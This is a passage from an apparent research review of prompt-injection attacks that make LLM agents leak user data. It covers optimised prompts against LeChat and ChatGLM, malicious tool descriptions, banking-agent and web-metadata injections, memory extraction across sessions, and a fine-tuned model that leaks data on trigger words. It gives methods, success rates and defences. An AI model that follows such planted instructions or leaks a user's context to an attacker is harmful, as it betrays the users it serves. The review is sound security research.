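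The missing experiment is an email call with a fixed body as long as a typical request, trained under the same limits as the leak. Comparing that call with the leak would show how much difficulty copying alone adds. Even without this experiment, the evidence rules out length as the main cause and favours a combination, in which the attacker has to use limited control both to produce an exact format and to copy text that changes.

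### How attempts fail

A leak can fail in six ways, which differ in what the attacker receives and what the user notices. In the invented examples below, the user has written "Move the picnic to Friday" and the attacker wants an email to X that contains this message. The last column assumes a runtime like the one Fu and colleagues describe, which hides any tool call it can parse and prints everything else.

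| Failure | Invented output | Result | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | `The picnic is now on Friday.` | Nothing leaks | An ordinary reply |
| Wrong function name | `EmailAPICall(to='X', body='Move the picnic to Friday')` | No such tool, so nothing leaks | The raw call |
| Valid call, wrong arguments | `EmailAPI(to='Y', body='Move the picnic to Friday')` | The message goes to the wrong address | Nothing |
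| Missing or paraphrased context | `EmailAPI(to='X', body='A question about an outing')` | The attacker gets the gist at most | Nothing |
| Extra text at the end | `EmailAPI(to='X', body='Move the picnic to Friday') Friday Fri` | The message leaks | The stray words |
| User's characters break the format | `EmailAPI(to='X', body='Move Tom's picnic to Friday')` | The body ends after "Tom", and the rest is unreadable | Usually the raw call |

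A syntax error in the call loses the data and tends to alert the user to the attack. If the call is valid but its content is wrong, the error stays hidden, so the attacker can leave the image in place and wait for the next user.

Bailey and colleagues' scoring doesn't quite match these outcomes because it compares the output with the template and never runs the call. If a user's request contains an apostrophe and the model copies it exactly, the output passes, even though real software might not be able to read it. If the model puts a backslash before the apostrophe, as a programmer would, the software can read the call, but the output fails because it no longer contains the exact message. These errors may not be common, but quotation marks and line breaks in requests cause the same problem.

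The optimised-text attack failed differently on the two tasks. Its average edit distance was 11.82 for the fixed string and 93.69 for the leak. For the fixed string, most outputs contained the whole sentence followed by some wrong tokens. The attack's success rate was 13.5% under the strict test, but software that searches the full output for a tool call would have found the target more than half the time. For the leak, the output often contained correct pieces of the template, such as the tool's name, but the model failed to fill in the rest properly and then kept writing. The correct output for the France request would be 121 characters long, so an average of almost 94 corrections suggests outputs much worse than damaged copies, even if part of the distance comes from surplus text at the end.

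### When software guarantees the syntax

In all the image experiments, the model had to write the call as plain text, with every bracket in place. Many current services support native function calling instead. The developer registers each tool with a list of its arguments, the model has had training in calling such tools, and the service returns the call separately from the reply. Some services also use constrained decoding. At every step, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

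P′(token) = P(token) / total probability of the allowed tokens

For instance, a colon might be the only token allowed after an argument's name. A quotation mark in the user's message must be escaped so that it doesn't end the text early.

This removes three of the six failures: the wrong function name, the extra text inside the call and the characters that break the format. The product then has two factors:

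P(leak) = P(call) × P(right arguments | call)

The software can't tell whether the user wanted the call, and an email with an empty or paraphrased body is still valid. The guarantee mostly helps the attacker. If 40 of the 90 tokens in the earlier illustration belong to the enforced format, the chance of success at 99% per token rises from 40.5% to 60.5%. The guarantee also eliminates the failures that would have printed a raw call on the user's screen. But the attacker can use only registered tools, and a developer can restrict an argument such as the recipient to a fixed list. The constraint usually covers only tool calls, so it doesn't prevent the model from writing an image address in its ordinary reply.

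In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the two factors separately, though with an attack written in natural language. The attacker publishes a tool whose name and description lead an agent to choose it and pass it the user's context. To score copying, they divide the edit distance in tokens by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. They average this score only over cases in which the agent called the tool.

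Getting the agent to call the tool more often did not ensure that it copied the user's prompt more accurately. An older, handwritten injection led the agent to call the tool only 14% of the time, but when it did, the copying score for the user's prompt was 0.84. ToolHijacker, an attack designed only to get a tool chosen, succeeded 85% of the time but had a lower copying score of 0.74. Another method, which raised the probability of the call's opening, got the tool chosen 80% of the time, with a copying score of 0.77.

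Jia and colleagues' own attack usually got the agent to make the call and copy short texts accurately. When the target was the current prompt, the agent made the call for 92% of users, with a copying score of 0.99. For a conversation history of three exchanges, the call rate was 89% and the copying score 0.85. For the list of installed tools, the call rate was 86%, and the names the agent passed on had an F1 score of 0.68, which combines the share of those names that were correct with the share of the real names included. The call rate hardly changed across the three targets, so most of the loss came from the arguments. Agents often pass a user's request to a tool in normal work, which may explain why the prompt was so easy to obtain. We can't predict from these scores how an altered image would do against the same agents.

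Results from ordinary tool use suggest that wrong argument values may remain a problem in larger models. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted a mistaken tool call into each of 200 tasks and measured how often agents still finished. With a wrong argument name, the completion rate fell by 15.4 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and by 6.5 for the 70-billion version. With a wrong value, it fell by 13.0 and 10.6 points. For Qwen2.5, a tenfold increase in size only reduced the loss from wrong values from 13.6 to 13.0 points. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference between names and values to reasoning, which they think improves less with size than the ability to follow a format. They measured how well models recover from errors, not how often they make them, so the results are only indirect evidence about leaks.

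A model's safety training can also leave an argument incomplete. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) attacked a fictitious banking agent and found that most models left out passwords even when the attack otherwise worked. These models disclosed other personal data, and were more likely to include the password when the attacker also asked for one or two other details.

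## Optimised text prompts tested on open models and commercial chatbots

In 2023, Bailey and colleagues' optimised text never produced a leak. In October 2024, Fu and colleagues reported in *Imprompter* that text found with the same basic method could make two commercial chatbots, LeChat from the French company Mistral and the Chinese service ChatGLM, send out parts of a conversation. Fu and colleagues had newer models, an easier goal and a better starting point for their search than Bailey and colleagues. In their attack, the attacker tunes an unreadable prompt on an open model, publishes it, and waits for a user to paste it into a chatbot or for an agent to read it. In the tests, the prompt always came as the latest message after a conversation, as it would if a user had pasted it.

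### Why the opening of the call gets extra weight

An attacker can't change a word in tiny steps as he can a pixel. Greedy coordinate gradient uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for each position in the prompt, tries a sample of them, and keeps the replacement that lowers a penalty the most. For a prompt x, the penalty in *Imprompter* is

penalty(x) = average of −log P(call | conversation, x) + λ × average of −log P(opening | conversation, x)

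Both averages are taken over the training conversations, each of which has its own target call. The opening is the text that all these calls start with, such as the tool's name and the attacker's web address.

The first term penalises errors equally wherever they occur. Suppose one candidate prompt gives a crucial bracket in the opening a probability of only 40%, while another makes the opening almost certain but gives nine tokens of the stolen text 90% each. Their penalties are nearly equal (0.92 and 0.95 with natural logarithms), yet the first prompt fails to call the tool more than half the time, while the second typically loses about one word of the stolen text. The second term, with its weight λ, increases the penalty for mistakes in the opening. The researchers left it out of both runs against GLM-4's browser tool and still got valid calls 92% and 87% of the time, so it isn't always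 necessary.

Fu and colleagues call their target "strictly harder" than a fixed command because the model must work out what to take from each conversation and then write it as a valid web address. This is plausible, but both of their attack goals depend on the conversation, so they have no results for a fixed command on the same models to compare with.

Their goal is also easier than a verbatim copy, because the address needs only a few important words or, in a second version, some personal details and the subject of the conversation. The researchers built the training targets for the first version by having the attacked model list keywords from each conversation, so the prompt had to trigger something the model could already do.

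Earlier attacks of this kind usually started from a meaningless string, but according to Fu and colleagues, the search almost never converges from there when the goal is this demanding. They started with a rough description of the request in ordinary language, which the search then replaced piece by piece, often with fragments of other languages. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, considers this disguise the new part of the work, because people had already used readable instructions to steal data through image links.

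### Optimised prompts against plain requests

The training and test conversations came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 53,000 exchanges between people and ChatGPT from late 2022 and early 2023. The researchers trained each prompt on 100 conversations and tested it three times on each of 100 others. They used the open models Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters), GLM-4 (9 billion) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion).

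The tests use three measures: syntax match, word extraction precision, and GPT-4o's judgement of whether the extracted words captured any salient information. Precision is calculated only for valid calls, while an invalid call counts as a "no" on the GPT-4o measure. Before computing precision, software drops filler words and reduces the rest to their stems, so that "booked" matches "booking".

The researchers found GPT-4o's verdicts unreliable and treat them as secondary. One useful keyword is also enough for a yes verdict, so the rate of yes verdicts can be high even when most of the conversation stays private.

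The table compares optimised prompts with requests that the researchers wrote by hand in plain English.

| Model and tool | Prompt | Correct syntax | Word precision | Judged to capture something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, image link | Optimised | 90.0% | 87.2% | 83.7% |
| | Plain | 86% | 86.1% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4, image link | Optimised | 89.6% | 77.1% | 71.0% |
| | Plain | 0% | – | 0% |
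| GLM-4, browser, words as a search query | Optimised | 92.4% | 85.6% | 91.5% |
| | Plain | 32.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| GLM-4, browser, words as a path | Optimised | 87.0% | 83.4% | 73.0% |
| | Plain | 63.6% | 48.3% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, browser | Optimised | 79.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| | Plain | 72.3% | 92% | 70.7% |

Optimisation made the most difference on GLM-4, the smallest of the three models. The plain request never got the model to write an image link. With the browser tool, where the words had to form a search query, the model wrote a valid call about a third of the time, but hardly any of the words came from the conversation.

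The Mistral Nemo results are harder to interpret. Both prompts produced valid calls at similar rates and with the same precision, but GPT-4o accepted the contents less than half as often for the plain request as for the other prompt. Precision counts any non-filler word from the conversation, even if it reveals nothing about the subject, so the plain request may have extracted less informative words. GPT-4o's inconsistency could also explain part of the gap.

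On Llama, the plain request did almost as well as the optimised prompt. With 100 conversations, the difference of four to seven points could be due to chance, and the comparison also favours the optimised prompts because each was the best of ten candidates from its run. When a model follows instructions well, optimisation seems to add little to the success rate and mainly hides the prompt's purpose. An attacker needs that disguise if a person has to paste the text, but much less on a hotel page, where the traveller never sees the hidden text that the assistant reads. Llama was the only large model in the study, though, and the disguise might also help an attacker if a product has training or filters against plainly worded injections.

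The team also tuned images for PaliGemma, an open vision model with 3 billion parameters. One image that started out blank white produced a valid call 83.4% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted the call's contents 63.0% of the time. The team's 2023 results for a web address containing the user's words were far lower, but those tests required an exact copy and limited how visibly the image could change.

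### From open models to LeChat and ChatGLM

The researchers had no access to the weights behind LeChat or ChatGLM. They chose these chatbots because each one's developer had released an open model that was probably similar, and because both could load web addresses. They couldn't test Meta's own assistant this way because its runtime deletes any web address the model writes, so the Llama results come from an agent they built.

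They tested the prompts on the commercial products with 98 of the test conversations, running each once. On LeChat, the keyword prompt produced a valid call in 84.7% of conversations, and GPT-4o found salient information in 66.3%. On ChatGLM, the figures were 99.0% and 59.2%. On the open model Mistral Nemo, the prompts optimised for it had produced about 90% valid calls, and GPT-4o had found salient information in 77 to 84%. The rate of valid calls therefore fell less on LeChat than the rate of salient information.

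A second prompt on LeChat produced valid calls more often, in 89 of 98 conversations (90.8%), but GPT-4o found salient information in only 35 (35.7%). The other 54 calls would have sent the attacker's server nothing useful. The researchers had tuned this prompt to collect personal details, then tested it on general conversations, which mostly contained none. The low rate of useful calls therefore reflects this mismatch as well as any difficulty the model had copying information.

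Jia and colleagues' 2026 attack through malicious tools responds differently to two kinds of failure. If the agent never calls the tool, their system looks for what made the tool's description unattractive. If the agent makes a valid call with poor contents, the system compares those contents with the real text to find what is missing.

When LeChat or ChatGLM failed to make a valid call, it usually printed a list of keywords as ordinary text. Occasionally it wrote the correct image link inside a code block, so the chat window showed the link instead of loading the image. In both cases, the model picked out the information and got only the format wrong.

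### Personal details

For the second goal, the researchers used WildChat, a later collection of real chatbot conversations. They found 49 conversations about jobs, visas and other applications that contained personal details, and replaced redacted details with invented ones. They trained on 24 of these and tested on the other 25, which averaged 7.4 personal details each.

Precision is the share of the terms sent that are real personal details from the conversation. It understates the attack a little because the prompt also asks for the conversation's subject, so a call with a name, a telephone number and "visa application" scores only two-thirds. Recall is the share of the available personal details that the call contains. Both measures cover only valid calls, so the last column multiplies recall by the rate of valid calls to estimate how much an average attempt would leak.

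| Target | Prompt | Correct syntax | Precision | Recall | Share of details leaked per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | Optimised | 100% | 79.8% | 47.0% | 47% |
| | Plain | 40.0% | 85.4% | 51.0% | 20% |
| LeChat | Optimised | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% | 41% |
| | Plain | 44.0% | 80.2% | 48.2% | 21% |
| GLM-4 | Optimised | 90.1% | 39.3% | 16.8% | 15% |
| | Plain | 52% | 71.7% | 61.0% | 32% |
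| ChatGLM | Optimised | 92.0% | 34.7% | 63.0% | 58% |
| | Plain | 40.0% | 89.1% | 48.1% | 19% |

The paper's abstract reports "a nearly 80% success rate in an end-to-end evaluation" for the attack on LeChat. The closest figure for the optimised prompt is its 79.8% precision on Mistral Nemo, which the researchers ran themselves. On LeChat, the prompt produced a valid call in all 25 conversations, but precision was 70.4% and the calls contained about 41% of the personal details, or roughly three per conversation. This is still a serious leak, because a name and a telephone number are enough to identify someone.

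On LeChat, the optimised prompt outperformed the plain request only because it produced a valid call more often. When the plain request worked, it extracted slightly more of the available details, though this comparison is based on only 11 valid calls. On GLM-4, the plain request would have leaked about twice as much per attempt as the optimised prompt.

Results on the open model predicted LeChat's behaviour well but ChatGLM's poorly. The optimised prompt in the table had a recall of 16.8% on GLM-4 and 63.0% on ChatGLM. Another prompt had a recall of 22.0% on GLM-4 but extracted no personal details from ChatGLM, although 96% of its calls were valid. Each of these calls contained a single term from the prompt itself. Fu and colleagues suspect that ChatGLM's model was much larger than the one they had downloaded and rather different from it.

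### Mistral's fix and later attempts at transfer

The researchers told Mistral about the attack on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity and, four days later, stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside addresses. The researchers confirmed that this blocked the attack. The change did not make the model any less likely to write the link, so a LeChat with another way to reach the web would have needed a separate defence. The ChatGLM team, which was told on 18 September, had only begun work on a fix when the paper came out.

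In its *Changelog*, Mistral credits Xiaohan Fu and Earlence Fernandes with the report. It notes that users had to paste in the prompt and provide personal data themselves, and states that "no data was exfiltrated", but doesn't explain how it determined this.

Promptfoo's *Agent Tool Misuse Attacks*, an entry in an online catalogue of attacks, records no independent reproduction of the results. The researchers published their code, so others could repeat the tests on open models, but they can't repeat the LeChat test in its original form because of Mistral's fix.

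Fu and colleagues warned that their prompts might not transfer to products with no similar open model, and expected optimising directly against a closed model to be extremely difficult. Within a year, two studies had shown that this was feasible for prompt injection in general. *Fun-tuning* (2025) used the service that lets customers fine-tune Google's Gemini models to guide its optimisation, and reached success rates of 65% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 82% on Gemini 1.0 Pro. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) compared pairs of candidate prompts using only the target model's written answers. Its success rate rose from 23.2% to 75.0% on GPT-4o and from 26.8% to 62.5% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Those models are now old, and neither set of rates measures how often a user's conversation would leak.

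The warning about transfer has held up better. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested attacks on simulated agents, using 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks. Attacks built on small open models succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 24 to 36% of the time on other models in the same Qwen family. *Imprompter* also had the advantage of a related target with LeChat, whose model was probably a close relative of Mistral Nemo.

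To deal with the fragile syntax of tool calls, Hofer and colleagues optimised their text to make the model announce the action in plain language, rather than giving the opening extra weight, and left the model to write the call in its own format. This worked better than aiming for the exact call. Even so, the gradient method succeeded only 24.1% of the time on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 45.2% for readable injections that GPT-5 wrote and revised based on the target's responses. Against GPT-5 itself, the readable injections succeeded about 5% of the time.

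## How often simulated agents leak user data

Hofer and colleagues compared readable and optimised injections in a simulation, and most figures on how often agents leak data come from tests like this. The researchers give the agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, along with invented data and mock tools that behave like real ones but affect only the simulation. They plant the attacker's text in something a tool will return, such as the file containing the bill. After the run, a program checks whether the agent finished the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted, usually by searching its tool calls for the private data.

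AgentDojo, a framework released in 2024, has become a standard for such tests. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests covering office work, Slack, banking and travel. It measures how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

Unlike in the optimisation experiments, the planted text is mostly ordinary language, and the agent can already call its tools. Broken syntax is therefore a minor problem for the attacker, and success depends mainly on whether the agent complies and how much private data it includes. A 20% leak rate for a message anyone could write can be more worrying than a 90% rate for an image that works on one open model.

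### Personal details from a banking agent

AgentDojo's own leak tests involved data inside content the attacker controlled, such as a security code in an email. In June 2025, Alizadeh and colleagues published tests of whether agents leak data they encounter while doing the user's work. They tested six models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which have 11 tools and 16 user requests. In the planted message, the attacker poses as the user, addresses the model by name, and asks it to email some personal details to an outside address before continuing.

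The message had four versions. One asked for the account balance and home address, one for the balance and password, one for all three, and one for the password alone. A trial counted as a success if any of the requested details leaked. The average success rate was around 20% for most models, while Llama 4 (17B) reached 40%.

Leak rates differed widely among the four requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked something 93% of the time when the request didn't mention a password, but every model except Llama 4 refused every time when the request asked only for the password. Three of the four requests mention the password, so a different mix would have produced very different averages for the same models.

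The researchers also counted password leaks separately. When the message asked for the password and one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed the password in three of the 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama 4 in two (12.5%). The other models withheld it, even when they sent the other detail. When the message asked for the password and two other details, every model except GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed the password at least once. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password when asked for one other detail but not two, which shows how much chance can affect results from 16 trials.

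Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training. If so, it seems to have made the models more careful about the word "password" than about instructions that arrive in a bank file, which does little to stop an attacker who wants a home address.

The attacks also disrupted the user's work. Most models completed 15 to 50 percentage points fewer tasks under attack, though GPT-4o lost only about 8 points and GPT-3.5 did slightly better than without an attack. Even when an attack fails to steal data, it can keep the agent from finishing a task such as paying a bill.

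To cover more kinds of banking, the researchers added 32 tasks, for a total of 48 in nine categories, and tested GPT-4o on them. The attacks succeeded about 15% of the time in most categories. They succeeded most often when the user wanted account information, changes to a profile or login, or help with security alerts, and less often for transfers and spending summaries. This makes sense, because an agent that has just looked up a balance already has the data, and a request to send it somewhere resembles the task it is already doing.

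Alizadeh and colleagues tested AgentDojo's four built-in defences on GPT-4o. The tool filter has the model limit itself to the tools the task needs. The detector is a small classifier that scans tool results and stops the run if it flags a likely attack. The third defence repeats the user's request after every tool result. The fourth puts markers around tool results and instructs the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Each cell below gives the result for the original 16 tasks, then for all 48.

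| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% / 81.2% | 79.7% / 68.9% | 7.8% / 11.4% |
| Tool filter | 50.0% / 83.3% | 42.2% / 72.1% | 3.1% / 1.0% |
| Injection detector | 43.8% / 47.9% | 28.1% / 39.3% | 0% / 1.5% |
| Repeated request | 25.0% / 79.1% | 32.8% / 69.3% | 0% / 7.3% |
| Markers | 78.8% / 73.1% | 71.7% / 62.0% | 7.0% / 10.3% |

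The two zeros are limited evidence because the sample is small. Sixteen tasks with four messages make 64 trials, and the 7.8% and 3.1% match five and two successes out of 64. Zero successes in 64 trials is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. When the request was repeated, the agent also completed only a quarter of its tasks, which gave it fewer chances to leak. With all 48 tasks, it completed far more and leaked 7.3% of the time.

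The added tasks can't fully explain that recovery. Even a perfect score on all 32 would raise a result of 4 out of 16 to only 36 out of 48, or 75%, so the agent probably did better on the original tasks in the second run too. Variation between runs may therefore account for part of the difference. The tool filter has the best results on the larger set, where it nearly eliminated leaks without making the agent less useful to the user. It removes tools the task doesn't need, so it should help less when the user's own task involves sending email.

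The scoring may inflate some rates. In the check that Alizadeh and colleagues print for a wider set of personal data, an item counts as leaked if it appears in either the logged tool calls or the agent's output. An account balance that the agent told only to its own user could apparently count as a leak.

### Text that passes for another speaker

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether knowing the user's and model's names helps the attacker. With neutral wording, the attack succeeded 12.7% of the time on GPT-4o. The correct names raised this to 16.8%, and a wrong name for either lowered it to 11.1%. These differences are small, but they agree with Ye and colleagues' finding that a command succeeds more often when the model registers it as user text.

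If a line on a hotel page sounds like the traveller, the assistant may therefore give it the same priority as the traveller's own words. It could make the same mistake with text that resembles a notice from the developer or a record of its own earlier work.

An attacker can also imitate the template's markers, so that the planted text seems to end the tool's message and begin one from the user. The runtime can remove forged markers from a tool result by checking for a list of known markers, but it has no such list for tone and phrasing. The markers in AgentDojo's defence may have had so little effect partly because they add another label without changing how the text inside reads.

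### Instructions in a web page's metadata

The user may never see the text containing the injection. Many assistants fetch a preview of any link that appears in a conversation, including the page's title and a description written for search engines. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in these titles and descriptions and measured what reached a server they controlled.

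Their agent ran on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had an invented access key in its context window. The user always asked for a summary of the page. The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text, and the agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. In half the runs, the instruction was to send the key in one request, and in the other half, to send it as four fragments in separate requests. The researchers ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

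The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88%), but in none of the 120 further runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received a harmless reply and the data left only through the network, so checking only the agent's replies would have missed these leaks.

Asking the agent to send the key in fragments made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 77% of runs, compared with 99% when it had to send the key whole. Splitting the key requires the model to track several pieces over several calls, and this is another case where a more demanding template fails more often. The 77% includes runs in which only some of the pieces arrived.

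Lan and colleagues report sensitive data in the first request of 26.3% of the runs with split requests, and somewhere in the first three requests of 15.8%. These figures are hard to use because they are inconsistent. By the study's own definition, any run that leaks in its first request also leaks in its first three, so the second figure can't be smaller than the first. The figures for whole keys don't have this problem. In those runs, the first request contained sensitive data 96.7% of the time.

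Lan and colleagues describe their success rates as a lower bound because they used simple instructions. They also say the set-up favoured the attacker, since the key was in plain view, the system prompt was minimal and nothing cleaned the page's text. The second point matters more for a working product, because products with larger models and stricter software could have much lower rates. The 88% success rate shows that attacks through metadata can work on a small model with few protections.

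A smaller set of runs shows that the measured leak rate depends on where a test checks for the leak. When the runtime allowed requests only to approved domains, the agent tried to send the key in all 30 runs and succeeded in none. A test that checked the model's output would have recorded a leak rate of 100%, while one that monitored the network would have recorded 0%. A warning in the system prompt reduced successful leaks to 67%. Markers around the web content made no difference, much as in the banking tests.

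### A tool that asks for the context

In the banking and web-page tests, the attacker's text is in a tool's output. In *ContextLeak*, Jia and colleagues put it in a tool's name and description instead, so once the user has installed the tool, the attacker doesn't need the agent to read a particular page. The description presents the tool as a natural place to start and the user's full context as necessary for it to work properly, without ever ordering the agent to reveal anything.

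The earlier call rates of 86 to 92% came from agents running on Qwen3-8B, the model that Jia and colleagues used to develop the descriptions. They also tried the finished descriptions on six other models. In each cell below, the first number is how often the agent chose the malicious tool. The second is how accurately it copied the context in those cases, from 0 to 1 (for the tool list, the F1 score).

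| Agent's model | User's prompt | Conversation history | List of installed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% / 0.94 | 66% / 0.71 | 60% / 0.80 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71% / 0.99 | 70% / 0.96 | 60% / 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82% / 1.00 | 77% / 0.83 | 70% / 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% / 0.98 | 65% / 0.90 | 56% / 0.91 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% / 0.91 | 65% / 0.94 | 66% / 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% / 0.95 | 67% / 0.91 | 85% / 0.89 |

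The attack transfers between models far better than the adversarial images did, presumably because a persuasive description means the same thing to every model. Nearly all of the drop in success came from agents choosing the tool less often. Once an agent had chosen it, the agent usually passed on an almost exact copy of the user data.

Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow a tool's stated requirements more faithfully, but the results in the table are too mixed to establish a link with capability. GPT-5.1 chose the malicious tool more often than GPT-4.1 for all three targets. However, Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model from the same family as the model used in development, chose it more often than GPT-5.1 for two of the three.

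These agents had few tools, typically three to five besides the malicious one, so an agent choosing at random would have picked it about a fifth of the time. In a harder test, the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 20 tools and targeted the stored conversation. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it picked the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, compared with 5 expected by chance, and then copied the conversation with an average score of 0.77. The lower rate could come from the model, the longer list of tools or both, because they changed at the same time. With 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%.

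While developing the attack, Jia and colleagues sorted attempts into three outcomes. In a tool failure, the agent never chose the tool. In low exfiltration, it chose the tool but passed on too little, scoring below 0.7 on a measure that combines accuracy and length. Full success meant a score of 0.7 or more. They didn't report how often each outcome occurred in the final tests.

The first two outcomes, tool failure and low exfiltration, also occur in the template attacks, when an image produces an ordinary reply with no call or an email call with an empty or paraphrased body. The other template failures mostly have no counterpart here, because the agent's software supplies the syntax and the attacker's own tool receives the data.

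The attack reaches only some of the data an agent holds. In most cases, the agent called only the malicious tool, so its context contained no documents or account details fetched by other tools. The banking attack instead targets data that the agent encounters during its task. Jia and colleagues also measured only the arguments the agent passed to the tool. Their test tool was harmless and sent nothing to an outside server.

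Four detectors that screened tool descriptions before installation missed 97 to 100% of the malicious tools. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any overt command in the descriptions.

### Memories from earlier sessions

Some assistants store past conversations and retrieve relevant parts later. Providers keep each user's memories separate, so other users can't request them directly. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that bypasses this separation by using a malicious tool to make the user's own agent disclose the memories.

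At every step, the software running the tested agents automatically finds the few records in memory closest in meaning to the latest text and adds them to the context window. The latest text is often a tool's result, so whoever controls the tool can influence which records are added. If the agent then includes those records in the arguments of another call to the tool, the attacker receives them and can return text on a new topic to retrieve others.

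A simple version of this attack works badly. When each result contains both a topic and an instruction to pass on the memories, the instruction also affects the search, so different topics keep retrieving the same records. Gao and colleagues therefore gave the instruction once, in a result that stayed in the conversation, and put only topics in the later results. They also planted text that could restart the process when the user asked about something else.

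The memory held 200 records from real conversations between patients and doctors. The table shows the share of these records that reached the tool when the agent ran on GPT-5-mini. This share measures how much leaks over a whole campaign, whereas the attack success rates above give the share of separate trials in which something leaked.

| How often the user's requests invoked the tool | Records extracted |
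|---|---|
| 200 times | 80.0% |
| Once, then unrelated questions in the same session | 14.0% |
| 5 times, with unrelated questions after each | 25.0% |
| 20 times, with unrelated questions after each | 47.0% |
| Once, then 200 routine questions in new sessions | 76.5% |

The best earlier method, adapted to this setting, extracted 30.0% of the records with 200 uses of the tool. Gao and colleagues call that condition unlimited, which is nearly accurate because each use allowed about five searches of the memory and each search returned three records. The agent therefore had roughly 3,000 chances to retrieve one of 200 records.

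The last row is the most alarming because a single use of the tool left an instruction in long-term memory that kept working in later sessions. The result also depends on what the user asks next. The 200 routine questions were deliberately close in meaning to the planted memory, so that the search would find it. With less similar questions, the share fell to 42.0%, which is still large for one use of a tool.

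Users would often have noticed that something was wrong. In the 80.0% condition, the agent properly answered only 61.5% of their questions and returned an error for the rest. Agent software usually limits the number of tool calls per question, and the attack sometimes used them all up.

Gao and colleagues also attacked agents on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, using the same medical records and no real users. On Dify, they extracted 53.0% with frequent use of the tool, 46.5% with occasional use in continuing sessions, and 34.0% when the attack had to persist across sessions. The corresponding figures for Coze were 60.5%, 67.5% and 29.5%. They write that most of these results exceed 50%, but only three of the six do. The cross-session rates are both less than half the earlier 76.5%, so that result depended heavily on conditions the researchers controlled. Even so, leaking a third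 of a patient's records is a serious problem, and separating users from one another does not prevent it.

### A model trained to leak

All the attacks above work on normally trained models. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) studies a different threat, in which an attacker fine-tunes an open model to leak data when certain words appear in a question, then publishes it as a specialised assistant, for example for people who care for relatives with dementia. When a user mentions one of the trigger drugs or topics, the model looks up what it has stored about the user and hides the data in what looks like an ordinary web search.

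Zhang and Pei trained three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters this way. On 1,000 questions that contained the trigger words, the models made the two calls in the right order 94 to 99% of the time. On 5,000 general questions, they did so at most 1.2% of the time, and their scores on a standard chat benchmark fell by less than 1%. A buyer who tested such a model on ordinary questions would therefore have little reason to suspect it.

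These rates can't be compared with those for prompt injection, because they measure how well the training worked rather than how often outside text overcomes a model's training. The defences also differ, since a filter on web pages can't remove an instruction that is in the model's weights.

Zhang and Pei also estimated that about 7.8 of ten profile details would leak after five turns if the attacker's replies steered the conversation toward details he still lacked. They calculated this figure and didn't observe it in conversations. The calculation assumes that the user keeps cooperating and that each turn succeeds independently with probability p, the product of the 97% trigger rate and the 81 to 89% chance that the attacker's reply gets through. Their printed formula for the expected total, 2(p + p² + … + p⁵), gives only about 5 to 6.5 details for those values. Their estimate drops to 2.6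 details if there is an even chance at each turn that the user loses interest or the trigger words disappear.

### From one attempt to many

A low rate per attempt offers limited comfort if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Hofer and colleagues' readable injections succeeded about 5% of the time against GPT-5. At that rate, an attacker's chance of at least one success is 40% after ten attempts, passes 50% at the 14th, and reaches 92% after 50. If a defence reduced the rate to 1%, the attacker would need 69 attempts to pass 50%.

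The formula applies only if attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. Often they aren't. Suppose a rate of 5% arises because an attack always works on one task in twenty and never on the others. An attacker who repeats it 50 times on the same task then has a 5% chance of success, rather than the 92% the formula gives. The banking results resemble this case in one respect, since most models refused a request for the password alone on every task but often revealed other details.

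Attempts are more plausibly independent when an attacker posts a message publicly and many people's agents read it during different tasks. The attacker is then likely to get someone's data but can't choose whose. To steal from one particular person, the attacker would need to vary the message after each failure, and the variations may fail for the same reasons. Alizadeh and colleagues tried choosing the best of four wordings for each task, which raised the success rate by only 2.5 percentage points over the best single wording. The other three wordings either rarely worked or worked mostly on tasks where the best one also did.

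## Recovering hidden system prompts and tool definitions

The researchers could detect leaks in the simulations because they had planted the private data and knew what to search for. An attacker who wants a product's hidden instructions has no original to compare against, so when the model produces a page of rules, the attacker has to decide whether it copied them, paraphrased them or made them up.

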